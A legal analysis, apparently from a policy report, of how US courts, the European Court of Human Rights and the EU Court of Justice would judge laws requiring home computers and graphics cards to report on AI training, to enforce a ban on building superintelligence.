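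The hobbyist could point to *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), where five justices said that Congress cannot use its power over interstate commerce to make people buy health insurance. She might argue that Congress likewise cannot force her to install a monitoring program. The government would answer that it was regulating a machine she had already chosen to buy and use, and that answer would probably defeat her claim.

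*Raich* has many critics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court Should Hear Case Seeking to Overturn Gonzales v. Raich* (2025) calls it one of the Court's worst decisions on federalism. Four Massachusetts cannabis businesses asked the justices to overrule it, but in December 2025 the Court declined to hear the case, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* (2025) reports.

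A pending case about alcohol could still affect the outcome. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down an 1868 federal ban on distilling spirits at home. Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban as a "necessary and proper" way of collecting alcohol taxes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tax Code’s Home Distilling Ban Is Lawful, Appeals Court Says* (2026). ABC News' *Supreme Court agrees to review Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to review the ban.

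The case the Supreme Court took, *Department of Justice v. McNutt*, concerns the power to tax, according to EconoTimes' *Supreme Court Takes Up Home Distilling Ban in Tax Power Dispute* (2026). Somin notes in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit did not consider the commerce power. John Ream, the distiller who lost in the Sixth Circuit, had gone further, asking the justices in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to overrule or clarify *Raich*. A ruling confined to taxation would leave *Raich* intact, but if the justices said something broader about what Congress may forbid people to do at home, lawyers would immediately apply it to computers.

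Even if Congress has the power, it would have to state clearly that the law applies in homes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The Supreme Court held that the law did not reach such a local crime because Congress had not clearly said that it did. Courts could read a superintelligence ban just as narrowly if it referred only to "facilities" or "hardware".

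### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators have tried to protect computer owners directly. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first such law, treats owning and using computing technology as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. Government actions that restrict private ownership or use of computers for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is essentially strict scrutiny. The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means, and gives examples such as preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

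The Act's definition of computing resources is broad, covering hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography, but the Act applies only to rules that restrict their "common or intended use". A city that prohibited residents from owning more than two graphics cards would clearly have to justify the limit. A rule that required a purchase record, or an attestation that never stopped the computer from working, might not restrict use at all. The owner would then have to argue that people use a machine less freely when it reports on them.

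The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, offers other states a nearly identical text. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* sets the same standard of justification but leaves out Montana's requirement that operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk management policy. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed in committee. New Hampshire's bill did not become law either; legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

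Neither text would protect anyone from a valid federal ban. Both bind only state and local government, and both say that they do not override federal law. They could not override it anyway, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law, including state constitutions. The protection also covers only lawful purposes, and training a model would no longer be lawful once Congress had banned it. These laws would matter more if Congress did nothing and a state or city tried to restrict home computing.

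A state that opposed a federal ban could still make enforcement harder by refusing to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to carry out background checks on gun buyers. For the same reason, Congress could not order Montana's police to inspect home computers, so a federal agency would have to send its own staff.

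## How would the European Court of Human Rights judge the monitoring of home computers?

The European Court of Human Rights treats almost any official collection of personal data as an interference with private life. A European computer owner would therefore have little trouble showing an interference, whereas an American owner would first have to persuade a judge that a report from her computer was a search. The argument in Europe would be about whether the state could justify the interference. The court has never considered a law that made every home computer report to the authorities, but it has ruled on DNA databases, the mass interception of emails, an order to decrypt private messages, and the search of a Swiss lawyer's home for an illegal telephone.

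### The steps of Article 8

The court first asks whether the state has interfered with the applicant's private or family life, home or correspondence. If it has, the government must show that the interference had a proper basis in law, pursued one of the aims that Article 8 lists, and was "necessary in a democratic society". A government that fails on any of these points has violated the Convention.

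Applicants must first show an interference with their private life, which is usually easy. The court considers what the records contain, how officials use them and what they can learn from them, but it has held that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it applied this even to the names and addresses of people who had bought prepaid SIM cards.

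A state is also responsible under Article 8 when it makes a company do the monitoring. When Russia required the messaging service Telegram to store its users' messages, the court held in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that Russia was responsible for the storage. States must even protect people from companies that act on their own initiative. In *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine violated Article 8 because its courts had not properly examined an employer's use of data from a man's work phone. The question of when a company becomes the government's agent, on which American judges disagree, would therefore matter much less to the European court.

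The second step requires a law that people can find and that is clear enough for them to foresee how it will affect them. The law must also limit officials' discretion. A secret instruction to chip makers would fail this test, and a statute that let an agency monitor "computing hardware" as it saw fit probably would too.

Governments rarely lose on the third step, which requires a permitted aim. These aims include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime, and a government could plausibly cite all three for a superintelligence ban.

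The court decides most cases on whether the interference was necessary. The government must show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the interference proportionate to its aim. National authorities make the first assessment, and the court leaves them some leeway, which it calls the margin of appreciation. This margin is wider when a government is choosing how to protect national security, and narrower when the measure affects an intimate part of someone's life or when most European states have agreed on a stricter rule. In surveillance cases the court often considers legality and necessity together, by asking whether the law contains enough safeguards against abuse.

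### Complaining without proof of being monitored

The rule on who can challenge a secret surveillance law comes from *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a Russian publishing company, complained that mobile operators had to install equipment that let the security services intercept calls. He had no evidence that anyone had listened to his calls, but the court heard his case and unanimously found a violation.

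The European Court of Human Rights has set out a two-part test for who may challenge a surveillance law. The court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because she belongs to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses a service. It then looks at the remedies available under national law. If there is no effective remedy, anyone the law covers may challenge it without showing that she was at particular risk. If there is one, the law is harder to challenge, because the applicant must show that something about her own situation makes surveillance a real possibility.

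The owner of a home computer could challenge the reports without this rule, because the law would openly require her machine to send them. The rule would help her challenge anything done without her knowledge, such as an official opening her workload log or examining her disk over the network.

A government might argue that a computer's owner agreed to the monitoring when she bought it. Hungary made a similar argument in *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026). A Hungarian police unit runs undercover "integrity tests" on public employees, in which officers might offer a doctor the chance to take a bribe while colleagues secretly film the meeting. A hospital doctor and three other public employees complained, although none knew of having been tested. Hungary said they had accepted the possibility by staying in their jobs. The court answered that people can give up a Convention right only knowingly,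 unequivocally and without constraint, and it would not expect them to change jobs to avoid surveillance. A computer owner could likewise argue that she had not freely agreed to monitoring if her only alternative was to live without a computer.

### Searching a home for forbidden equipment

The closest precedent for inspecting a home computer is a case about a cordless telephone. In December 1991, Swiss officials monitoring radio traffic picked up a private conversation on a frequency reserved for aircraft. They traced it to Bruno Camenzind, a lawyer in Fribourg, who seemed to be using a type of telephone that Switzerland had not approved. An area director of the post and telecommunications authority, not a judge, signed a warrant to search his home.

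Two officials arrived the next month. Camenzind read the file, called a lawyer and asked that only one of them do the search. That official spent about two hours going through every room, including the cellar, but only checked whether the telephones and television sets were approved models. He opened no drawers and read no documents, and he did not find the telephone.

In *Camenzind v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held by eight votes to one that a home search had not violated Article 8. The court said it had to be especially vigilant because no judge had approved the search. But Swiss law required a written warrant from a senior official, trained staff, a record of the search and, in principle, an independent witness, and this search had been very limited. The court had ruled differently in 1993 in *Funke v. France* and two related cases, where French customs officers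 could decide how often, how long and how widely to search people's homes.

But the Strasbourg judges unanimously found that Switzerland had violated Article 13 of the Convention, which entitles people to an effective remedy in their own country. The Swiss Federal Court had refused to consider whether the search was lawful because it was already over. A monitoring law would therefore have to let owners challenge an inspection after it has ended.

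A government could use *Camenzind* to defend an inspector who enters a home, counts the graphics cards and leaves. It could do so even for a minor breach, since the authorities later fined Camenzind only 150 Swiss francs, which he never had to pay because the time limit for prosecution ran out. But the decision offers much less support for inspecting homes at random, because the officials had already heard Camenzind using the telephone.

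The court's case law also offers little support for reading what is on a computer. In *Sérvulo & Associados v. Portugal* (2015), the court accepted a search of a law firm's computers in a corruption investigation, but a judge had authorised the search, investigators had selected files by keyword, and a judge had reviewed what they took. National courts have applied similar standards. In May 2026, Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled a law on computer searches because it lacked rules on retention, deletion and limits on processing, Turkish Minute (2026) reported.

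The European Court of Human Rights considered a much broader search in *Grande Oriente d'Italia v. Italy*. An Italian parliamentary commission was investigating whether the Mafia had infiltrated Freemasonry. When a Masonic association refused to hand over the names of its members in Calabria and Sicily, the commission ordered a search of its premises and took papers, computer equipment and lists of more than 6,000 people. In July 2026 the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges for the most important cases, held by 16 votes to one that Italy had violated Article 8.

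The judges gave Italy wide leeway in organising parliamentary inquiries, but less when an inquiry used force against outsiders. The order covered about 25 years of membership, and Parliament could keep copies indefinitely. No independent body had approved the search, and the association had no way to challenge it afterwards. The judges said that a court or another impartial body could provide the necessary check, before or after the search.

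In December 2024, an earlier judgment in the same case by a smaller panel had put more weight on suspicion. It found too little evidence or reasonable suspicion to justify such a wide search, according to the court's summary, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2024). The Grand Chamber accepted that the search was sufficiently connected to the inquiry and decided the case on the missing safeguards. Its ruling would give a government only weak support for arguing that officials can search without suspecting the owner, because the judges said they were not applying their usual standards for criminal and administrative searches. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), an administrative case, the court found that Italian law gave tax inspectors too much discretion over visits to business premises, where people normally have less protection than at home.

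### Keeping data on people nobody suspects

In 2001, British police arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery and Michael Marper for harassment. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, but the law allowed the police to keep them indefinitely.

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the government argued that its DNA database solved crimes, because profiles it would once have had to destroy had been matched to thousands of offences, including 114 murders. The court accepted that the database was useful but noted that the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many had depended on keeping innocent people's data. It unanimously found a violation. Its main criticism, quoted in EDRi's *ECHR decided against the UK DNA Database*, was of the "blanket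 and indiscriminate nature" of the powers to keep data. The police kept the data whatever the person's age and however minor the alleged offence, and few people could get their data deleted.

The court was also troubled that the state treated unconvicted people in the same way as convicted people. Compulsory monitoring could raise a similar concern, since millions of law-abiding owners would have to keep proving that they were not committing a serious crime. The judgment also suggests that a government would need evidence that its scheme catches people, and that it could not keep everyone's reports just because they might one day be useful.

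A blanket rule can still be lawful if the data reveal little. In *Breyer*, German law required telephone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a SIM card. The court upheld the law by six votes to one because the data were not very personal and did not show whom people called or where they went. The companies also had to delete the data after a fixed period.

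Records of what people do are much harder to justify. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), a former judge convicted of taking bribes complained that the evidence included call data that Slovenian companies had to store about all their customers. The court found a violation. *Surveillance measures* (2025), a guide from the court's registry, cites the case as an example of the stricter scrutiny applied when a state requires data to be kept on every user of a service.

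A case about bank records shows how far the Convention differs from the American third-party doctrine. In January 2026, the court found in *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* that the Italian tax authority's access to people's banking data had violated Article 8 (Data Protection Report, *Tax authorities access to individuals banking data*, 2026). The law gave officials "unlimited discretion" and lacked clear conditions and effective judicial review, according to VATupdate's *Unbridled access to bank data by tax authorities violates Article 8 ECHR* (2026). The court also told Italy to change its law.

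### Mass surveillance with safeguards

The court has, however, allowed intelligence agencies to collect revealing data about people they do not suspect. After Edward Snowden disclosed secret American and British surveillance programmes in 2013, civil-liberties groups and journalists complained to the court about Britain's bulk interception. GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, tapped the cables that carry internet traffic, used computers to filter the messages, and let analysts read some of the results.

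In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber held that Article 8 does not forbid bulk interception, which it accepted states need to discover unknown threats. States have wide leeway to decide whether they need such a system, but less in how they run it. The Court reasoned that the interference grows as the process advances, from slight when a computer copies a stream of messages and discards most of them to serious when an analyst reads a particular person's emails. The law must therefore provide "end-to-end safeguards", with an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage.

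The court still ruled unanimously against Britain because of three defects. A government minister approved the interception, but the court required approval by someone independent of the executive. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a particular individual, for example by email address, without first getting internal approval.

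A government could adapt this reasoning to home computers, since it too would be looking for unknown people who posed a grave threat. A yes-or-no attestation would resemble the first, automatic stage of interception, and officials would become involved only after a "no". It would be milder than interception in one respect, because the state would never receive anyone's messages.

Bulk interception is only partly comparable to monitoring home computers. The registry's *Surveillance measures* notes that states generally direct bulk interception at international communications and use it mainly for foreign intelligence. A monitoring law would apply to a state's own residents in their homes, and they could be imprisoned as a result. The court has usually expected some suspicion of the individual in domestic criminal investigations.

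*Szelényi* poses a serious difficulty for regular attestation of home computers. Hungary carried out 8,830 integrity tests in about ten years, and 137 of them led to criminal or administrative proceedings. The court accepted that the tests could deter and expose corruption, but held that the state could not use them indiscriminately and needed intelligence suggesting that the employees in question might be corrupt. Regular attestation would test every owner without any such intelligence. The best answer for a government defending attestation is that an integrity test is much more intrusive, because officers deceive the employee and may secretly watch or record her, whereas an attestation openly checks one fact about a machine.

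### Weakening everyone's security to reach a few

In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six people it suspected of terrorism-related activities. All six used Telegram's "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without creating a back door that would weaken encryption for all its users. A Russian court fined the company and another ordered the app blocked, though it still worked in Russia when the European Court of Human Rights decided the case.

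Anton Podchasov, an ordinary Telegram user, complained about the law behind the order. It required services to store the contents of everyone's messages for six months and data about those messages for a year, give the security services access, and help decrypt anything encrypted. The court found in *Podchasov* that each part violated Article 8. The storage covered every user, with or without any reason for suspicion. The security services could reach the data directly without showing anyone a court order. The duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for everyone, including people who posed no threat, and criminals could exploit the same weakness.

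The ruling on decryption matters because better safeguards might not have saved that part of the law. Even an honest official with a judge's order would have needed a back door that endangered millions of other people. The European Audiovisual Observatory considers the judgment highly relevant to every state that has joined the Convention. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) similarly interprets it as a message to other European governments that were considering back doors in messaging services.

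But *Podchasov* comes from a panel of seven judges, not the Grand Chamber, and the Russian government offered no evidence to contradict Telegram's technical claim. A government with good experts might persuade the court that its method put nobody else at risk. The judges also acknowledged that encryption helps criminals, and referred to calls for ways to investigate them without weakening encryption.

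The two lines of cases are compatible, but they have different implications for a monitoring law. Bulk interception exposes many people's messages to the state but leaves their phones and computers as safe from thieves as before. A back door makes everyone's messages less secure, even if the state uses it to read only six people's. Independent approval and supervision can reduce the risk that officials abuse interception, but supervising officials does not fix the technical weakness that a back door creates.

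Compulsory monitoring could create either problem, depending on its design. A yes-or-no attestation need not weaken anything. A system that let an authority install software on every computer, or read its disk, would in effect be a back door. Anyone who stole the authority's keys could take over millions of machines at once. A less obvious risk is that an owner might have to delay an urgent security update until the authority approved it, if the computer complied only when it ran approved software.

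Hacking selected machines avoids some of this, but the court has not decided how far police may go. In 2020, French investigators placed malware on phones that used EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals. They collected data from more than 66,000 users, according to *EncroChat*, a chronology of the litigation. Two people complained to the court in *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024). The court accepted that they could bring a case without admitting they had used the network, since requiring that admission would have forced them to incriminate themselves. But it rejected their complaints because they had not first used the remedy available in the French courts, so it did not rule on the hacking.

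Two pending cases could change the safeguards that the European Court of Human Rights expects, although neither involves monitoring everyone. *Silgir v. Germany (No 2)* concerns encrypted phone data that police in one country obtained and prosecutors in another used. Fair Trials, an organisation that campaigns for defendants' rights, intervened in the case in March 2026. In June a panel referred *Knopp v. Hungary* to the Grand Chamber. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 4 26* (2026), the applicant, an 88-year-old businessman under investigation in the United States, fears that Hungary recorded his calls and monitored his emails at the Americans' request.

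### Safeguards a monitoring law would need

The court has never drawn up a list for home computers. Its lists for telephone tapping and bulk interception overlap heavily, though, and a government that wanted its monitoring law to survive would need to provide at least the following:

1. The statute would have to define which machines must report, what they must reveal, and which breaches allow officials to go further.

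2. A body independent of the government would have to approve the programme before it began, and approve any later decision to open an owner's log or inspect her machine. *Big Brother Watch* does not require this body to be a court, but the agency that ran the monitoring could not approve its own requests.

3. Officials would need evidence about a particular owner before they took an intrusive step. A single "no" might not be enough if most alarms came from faulty chips or failed updates.

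4. The agency could use the data only to enforce the ban. The law would have to say when, if ever, it could pass them to the police, the tax authorities or another country.

5. The law would have to limit how long the monitoring lasted and how long anyone kept the results. An agency could delete a "yes" almost immediately.

6. Whoever held the data would have to see an authorisation before handing them over. In both *Zakharov* and *Podchasov*, the court criticised Russia for giving its security services direct access.

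7. An independent supervisor would need access to the agency's records and the power to stop unlawful monitoring.

8. Owners would have to learn what had happened to them and have somewhere to complain. Hungary told employees only that an integrity test had taken place and had ended, which the court thought gave them too little information to challenge it.

The court would want more detailed rules for monitoring that reveals more. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), it applied less strict standards to the satellite tracking of a bombing suspect's movements than to telephone tapping, because a person's location reveals less about their opinions and feelings. An attestation that reveals one fact could probably operate under simpler rules than a workload log.

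Even with a complete set of safeguards, a monitoring law could fail if the court found that the danger did not justify monitoring. In *Camenzind* the court examined the safeguards in Swiss law and then separately considered whether the particular search was proportionate. Judge Vahe Grigoryan, the only dissenter in *Grande Oriente*, accused the majority of conflating these questions by treating the lack of safeguards as decisive without weighing the search against the danger from the Mafia.

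### Applying Article 8 to the four measures

Keeping a record of who buys a powerful chip would interfere with the buyer's private life, but the court would probably allow it. The record resembles the SIM-card register in *Breyer* and covers far fewer people. After *Ferrieri*, the law would have to specify when officials could consult the record and let buyers challenge improper access. The law should also require the record to be deleted at some point, for example once the chip was too old to matter.

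A yes-or-no attestation has a better chance in Strasbourg than in an American court, because the Strasbourg court does not presume that an interference requires a warrant. The judges could take full account of how little the attestation reveals. The government would still have to prove a pressing social need, which it could not do while home computers remain far too weak for dangerous training. If that changed, and if independent experts confirmed that the system did not make computers less secure, the court might accept the attestation as a mild form of bulk surveillance. It might equally follow *Szelényi* and refuse to let the state test everyone to find a few offenders, since no existing judgment settles the question.

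A law requiring every computer to send a workload log to an authority would probably violate Article 8. The log would record people's activities at home for as long as they owned a computer, and the court has repeatedly objected to blanket storage of less intimate data. Keeping the log sealed inside the machine would help the government less than it might in the United States, because under *Podchasov*, storage required by law is an interference even if no official ever looks at the data. The government would have a better case if it limited the log to unusually powerful machines, recorded only the number of operations, erased old entries after a few weeks, and required independent approval to read the remaining ones.

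The court's judgment of an inspection would depend on the reason for it and on what the inspector examined. If officials had evidence against an owner, *Camenzind* suggests that they could enter her home to look for forbidden hardware, possibly even without a judge's approval. Searching her files would require tighter limits and, in practice, a judge's approval. Random inspections of homes would probably fail unless the government had formally derogated from Article 8 in an emergency, and perhaps even then. Inspection over the network would be hardest to defend if every computer had to contain a way in, because the court would object, as it did in *Podchasov*, however rarely officials used that access.

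## How would the EU Charter's proportionality test apply?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled for more than a decade on laws that make phone and internet companies keep records about all their customers in case the police need them. A yes-or-no attestation would reveal far less than those records do, and a government defending one before the CJEU would base its case on that difference.

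Article 7 of the EU Charter protects private and family life, the home and communications, much as the Convention does. Article 8 of the Charter separately protects personal data. It requires anyone who processes such data to do so fairly, for a stated purpose, and with the person's consent or another basis in law.

Article 52(1) sets the test for limiting either right. The law must provide for the limit, and the limit must leave the essence of the right intact and genuinely serve an objective of general interest. It must also be proportionate, so the court asks whether it is suitable for its aim, whether it goes further than is strictly necessary, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, the Charter must protect it at least as well, so a scheme that the European Court of Human Rights has found to violate that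 right should also fail before the EU Court of Justice.

### When the Charter applies

A national monitoring scheme would come under the Charter only if it implemented EU law. In *Privacy International* (2020), the CJEU rejected governments' argument that security measures always fall outside EU law because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The British government had ordered telecoms companies to give its intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications and locations. The CJEU held that the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications, applied because the companies had to process data to obey the order. It also ruled that EU law forbids states from making general and indiscriminate demands for such data.

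The directive would not have applied if the agencies had collected the data themselves. The CJEU (2024) repeated this limit in *Landeck*, where Austrian police had tried to unlock a drug suspect's phone without involving any telecoms company. The Charter still applied in that case, because a separate EU directive covers data that police and prosecutors process. But that directive excludes national security work. An intelligence agency that broke into home computers on its own might therefore not be bound by the Charter, although the Convention would still apply.

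The reasoning in *Privacy International* does not apply straightforwardly to device makers. A telecoms company handles its customers' communications every day, while a graphics card maker may have no contact with a card after selling it. If the law only required makers to build in an attestation function, and each owner's computer sent the results directly to the authority, the maker might not process any personal data.

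EU law would still reach most such schemes. If the maker or an intermediary handled the answers, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. Its exemption for fighting crime and protecting public security covers "competent authorities", not companies. The strict rules on keeping data also extend beyond telecoms. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* reports that the CJEU held in 2020 that the GDPR prevents states from making hosting providers keep their users' personal data generally and indiscriminately.

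If the answers went only to the authority, its use of them would come under the GDPR or the police directive, unless it was a security service. A national rule that kept ordinary graphics cards off the market would also restrict trade between member states. In *Pfleger* (2014), a case about Austrian gambling machines, the CJEU held that a state must respect the Charter when it justifies a restriction on free movement. If the EU itself passed the law, the Charter would apply anyway, because it always binds the EU's institutions.

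A government might try to avoid data protection law by making the answers anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. An authority that received only anonymous "yes" messages through an intermediary might therefore hold no personal data. But it would need a way to identify the owner after a "no", and the intermediary would still be processing personal data.

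Owners or manufacturers would probably have to bring the challenge. The EU's data protection supervisor might not be able to do it for them, as a November 2026 ruling shows. The supervisor had ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to sort or delete large amounts of personal data, and the EU then changed the law so that Europol could keep some of them. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that the CJEU refused to hear the supervisor's complaint because the change did not directly affect the supervisor's own legal position. The court did not decide whether Europol's use of the data was lawful.

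### The consent rule for a user's own equipment

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive also bars anyone from storing information on a user's "terminal equipment", or accessing information already there, without the user's consent. The term covers phones, computers and other devices that connect to a public network. This rule is why European websites ask about cookies. In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. Anonymous attestations would therefore still need consent or a legal exception.

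The directive exempts access that serves only to transmit a communication and access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. Someone who switches on a computer to play a game has not asked the state to check it for illegal AI training, and has not consented to the check either if the only graphics cards on sale have reporting built in.

A member state could still override Article 5(3) by statute, because Article 15(1) allows exceptions for national security, public security and the fight against crime if they are necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The EU could also write an exception into a new regulation, as it did temporarily to let companies scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Both kinds of exception must satisfy the Charter. Under Article 5(3), European owners therefore need not argue, as Americans do, about whether code on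 their processors is a trespass, but the article would not stop a government that could justify the code.

### Keeping data about everyone

The CJEU's strict approach began with *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had required phone and internet companies to keep data about every customer's communications for six months to two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged national laws based on the directive. The CJEU declared the whole directive invalid because it covered people with no connection to any crime and did not properly limit who could see the data.

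The day after the judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data, but Sweden insisted that its national law still applied. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the CJEU held that member states could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, even serious crime. They could require retention only for a targeted group, such as people linked to a serious offence or living in an area with a high risk of such offences.

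France, Belgium and other governments pressed the CJEU to relax this rule, and it partly did so in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The court reasoned that such a threat can itself connect the whole population to the measure's purpose. But a court or an independent body must be able to review the order, and the retention "cannot be systematic in nature".

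The Irish courts later referred *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022) to the CJEU, a case involving a man convicted of murder partly on the basis of phone data. The European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The CJEU rejected this, distinguishing a concrete threat to national security from the general and permanent risk that people will commit serious crimes.

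In 2024 the court further loosened the limits on governments. The case concerned a French anti-piracy authority that received the internet (IP) addresses of people who shared copyrighted files and asked their internet providers for names. In 2020 the CJEU had considered the general retention of IP addresses a serious interference, because the addresses can reveal everything a person does online. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* explains that the court no longer considers such retention serious if the provider keeps the addresses strictly apart from names and other data, so that nobody can build a picture of a person's life.

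The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, reproduces the conditions in *CJEU Case C-470/21 / Judgment* (2024). Officials may use the data only to identify a suspect. They need approval from a court or an independent body before linking a repeat offender's name to the titles of the files, and a person must be involved in that decision. An independent body must also check the whole system regularly, including whether it detects offences reliably.

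Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, describe the result as a hierarchy, in which more revealing data require a more important purpose:

| What companies keep about everyone | Purpose that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Names and other identity details | Any crime |
| IP addresses, strictly separated from other data | Any crime |
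| IP addresses without that separation | Serious crime, for a limited time |
| All traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security, for a limited time |

The last row may soon change. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the judges, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. States could then make companies keep such data about everyone, even to fight crime, if the companies separated the data so strictly that nobody could combine them. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) notes that the opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun to deliberate. Szpunar still found the Belgian law before the court unlawful, because it required no real separation and sometimes let companies decide what to keep and for how long.

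Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital-rights groups, urge the court to reject the proposal. They point out that the court has always treated retaining data and accessing it as separate interferences, so safeguards on access cannot by themselves justify retention. The Czech Supreme Court took the strict view in January 2026, when it rejected the state's final appeal and confirmed that Czech retention law conflicts with EU law, according to EDRi's *Czech ministry apologizes to journalist for blanket collection of mobile phone data*. The European Parliament's research service considers the prospects for a new EU retention law uncertain because at least one influential member state has reservations (EPRS, 2026).

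### Screening passengers and unlocking phones

The CJEU's closest precedent for checking everyone automatically concerns air travel. An EU directive makes airlines send national authorities the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, and computers compare these details with police databases and risk criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU (2022) called this a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime and a serious interference. It upheld the directive, but interpreted it so narrowly that governments had to change how they used it.

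Authorities may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They can keep every passenger's data for six months, but after that only the data of people whom objective evidence connects to a risk of these crimes. They may not use self-learning AI that changes the risk criteria without human review. The court also noted that in 2018 and 2019, human checks cleared at least five of every six people the computers had flagged. It therefore held that the system's suitability depended essentially on staff checking each match.

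The directive is permanent and lets governments screen flights that cross the EU's outer border without showing a current terrorist threat. But for flights within the EU, the CJEU allowed blanket screening only for a limited period and only when a member state could show a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, the state may screen only particular routes or airports that it has a specific reason to select.

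Different limits apply when officials search one person's device. The Austrian suspect in *Landeck* was accused of a drug offence with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Police tried twice to unlock his phone without asking a prosecutor or a judge, and failed both times. He learned of the attempts only when an officer testified in court. The CJEU held that even a failed attempt counts as processing data. It refused to limit phone searches to serious crimes, because that would leave too many other crimes unpunished. But it required the legislature to define the relevant factors, particularly the kinds of offence. It also required officials to get prior approval from a court or an independent body, except in urgent cases.

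### A daily answer from every graphics card

Suppose an EU regulation required manufacturers to make every new graphics card send a daily yes-or-no attestation to an authority. "Yes" would mean the card had stayed below a set number of AI operations over the previous weeks, and "no" would lead to an inquiry. A gamer sues, and her national court asks the CJEU whether the regulation is valid.

The judges would first ask whether the law provides for the interference clearly enough. The regulation would have to define the limit, name the authority, and say what follows a "no" and when the authority must delete the answers. It could leave technical details to engineers, but it should not let manufacturers choose what a card reports, which was one of the faults Szpunar found in the Belgian law. The limit could also be a problem if it can change. MIRI's draft treaty would let a technical body lower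 its thresholds as algorithms improve, but in the EU only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law. A change that extended monitoring from a few thousand enthusiasts to every gamer would probably count as essential.

The attestation should easily pass the next step, respect for the essence of the right. In *Schrems* (2015), the CJEU said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. The retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* did not compromise it, because the directive did not cover content, and a daily "yes" reveals much less than the data that directive required companies to keep. The gamer could object only if the authority could remotely change the card's firmware to make it report more. The regulation should therefore make such changes technically impossible as well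 as illegal.

The objective should not be controversial either. The court readily accepts public security and the fight against serious crime as legitimate objectives, and preventing people from building a dangerous AI system would fall under both.

Suitability is harder to show than it looks, even though the CJEU does not require a measure to catch everyone. When opponents of the retention directive argued that criminals could communicate anonymously, the judges replied that this limited the directive's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable. The regulation would therefore not fail merely because old cards never reported. But to catch offenders who kept new cards offline, the authority would have to treat a failure to report as suspicious or make cards stop working after a few weeks without contact. Either would burden people who had a poor connection or had put a computer in storage.

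A more awkward problem is that each card reports only on itself. A card with a third of an H100's capacity can realistically perform about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a day. It would take nearly two years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval in MIRI's draft, but 48 such cards working together would take only two weeks. Each would have done about 2 × 10^20 operations, no more than a card on which a student had run a small, legal AI project continuously for the same two weeks. A per-card limit low enough to flag the cluster would therefore also flag the student. The authority could distinguish them if it knew which cards were in the same place, but then the attestation would reveal more than a yes or a no.

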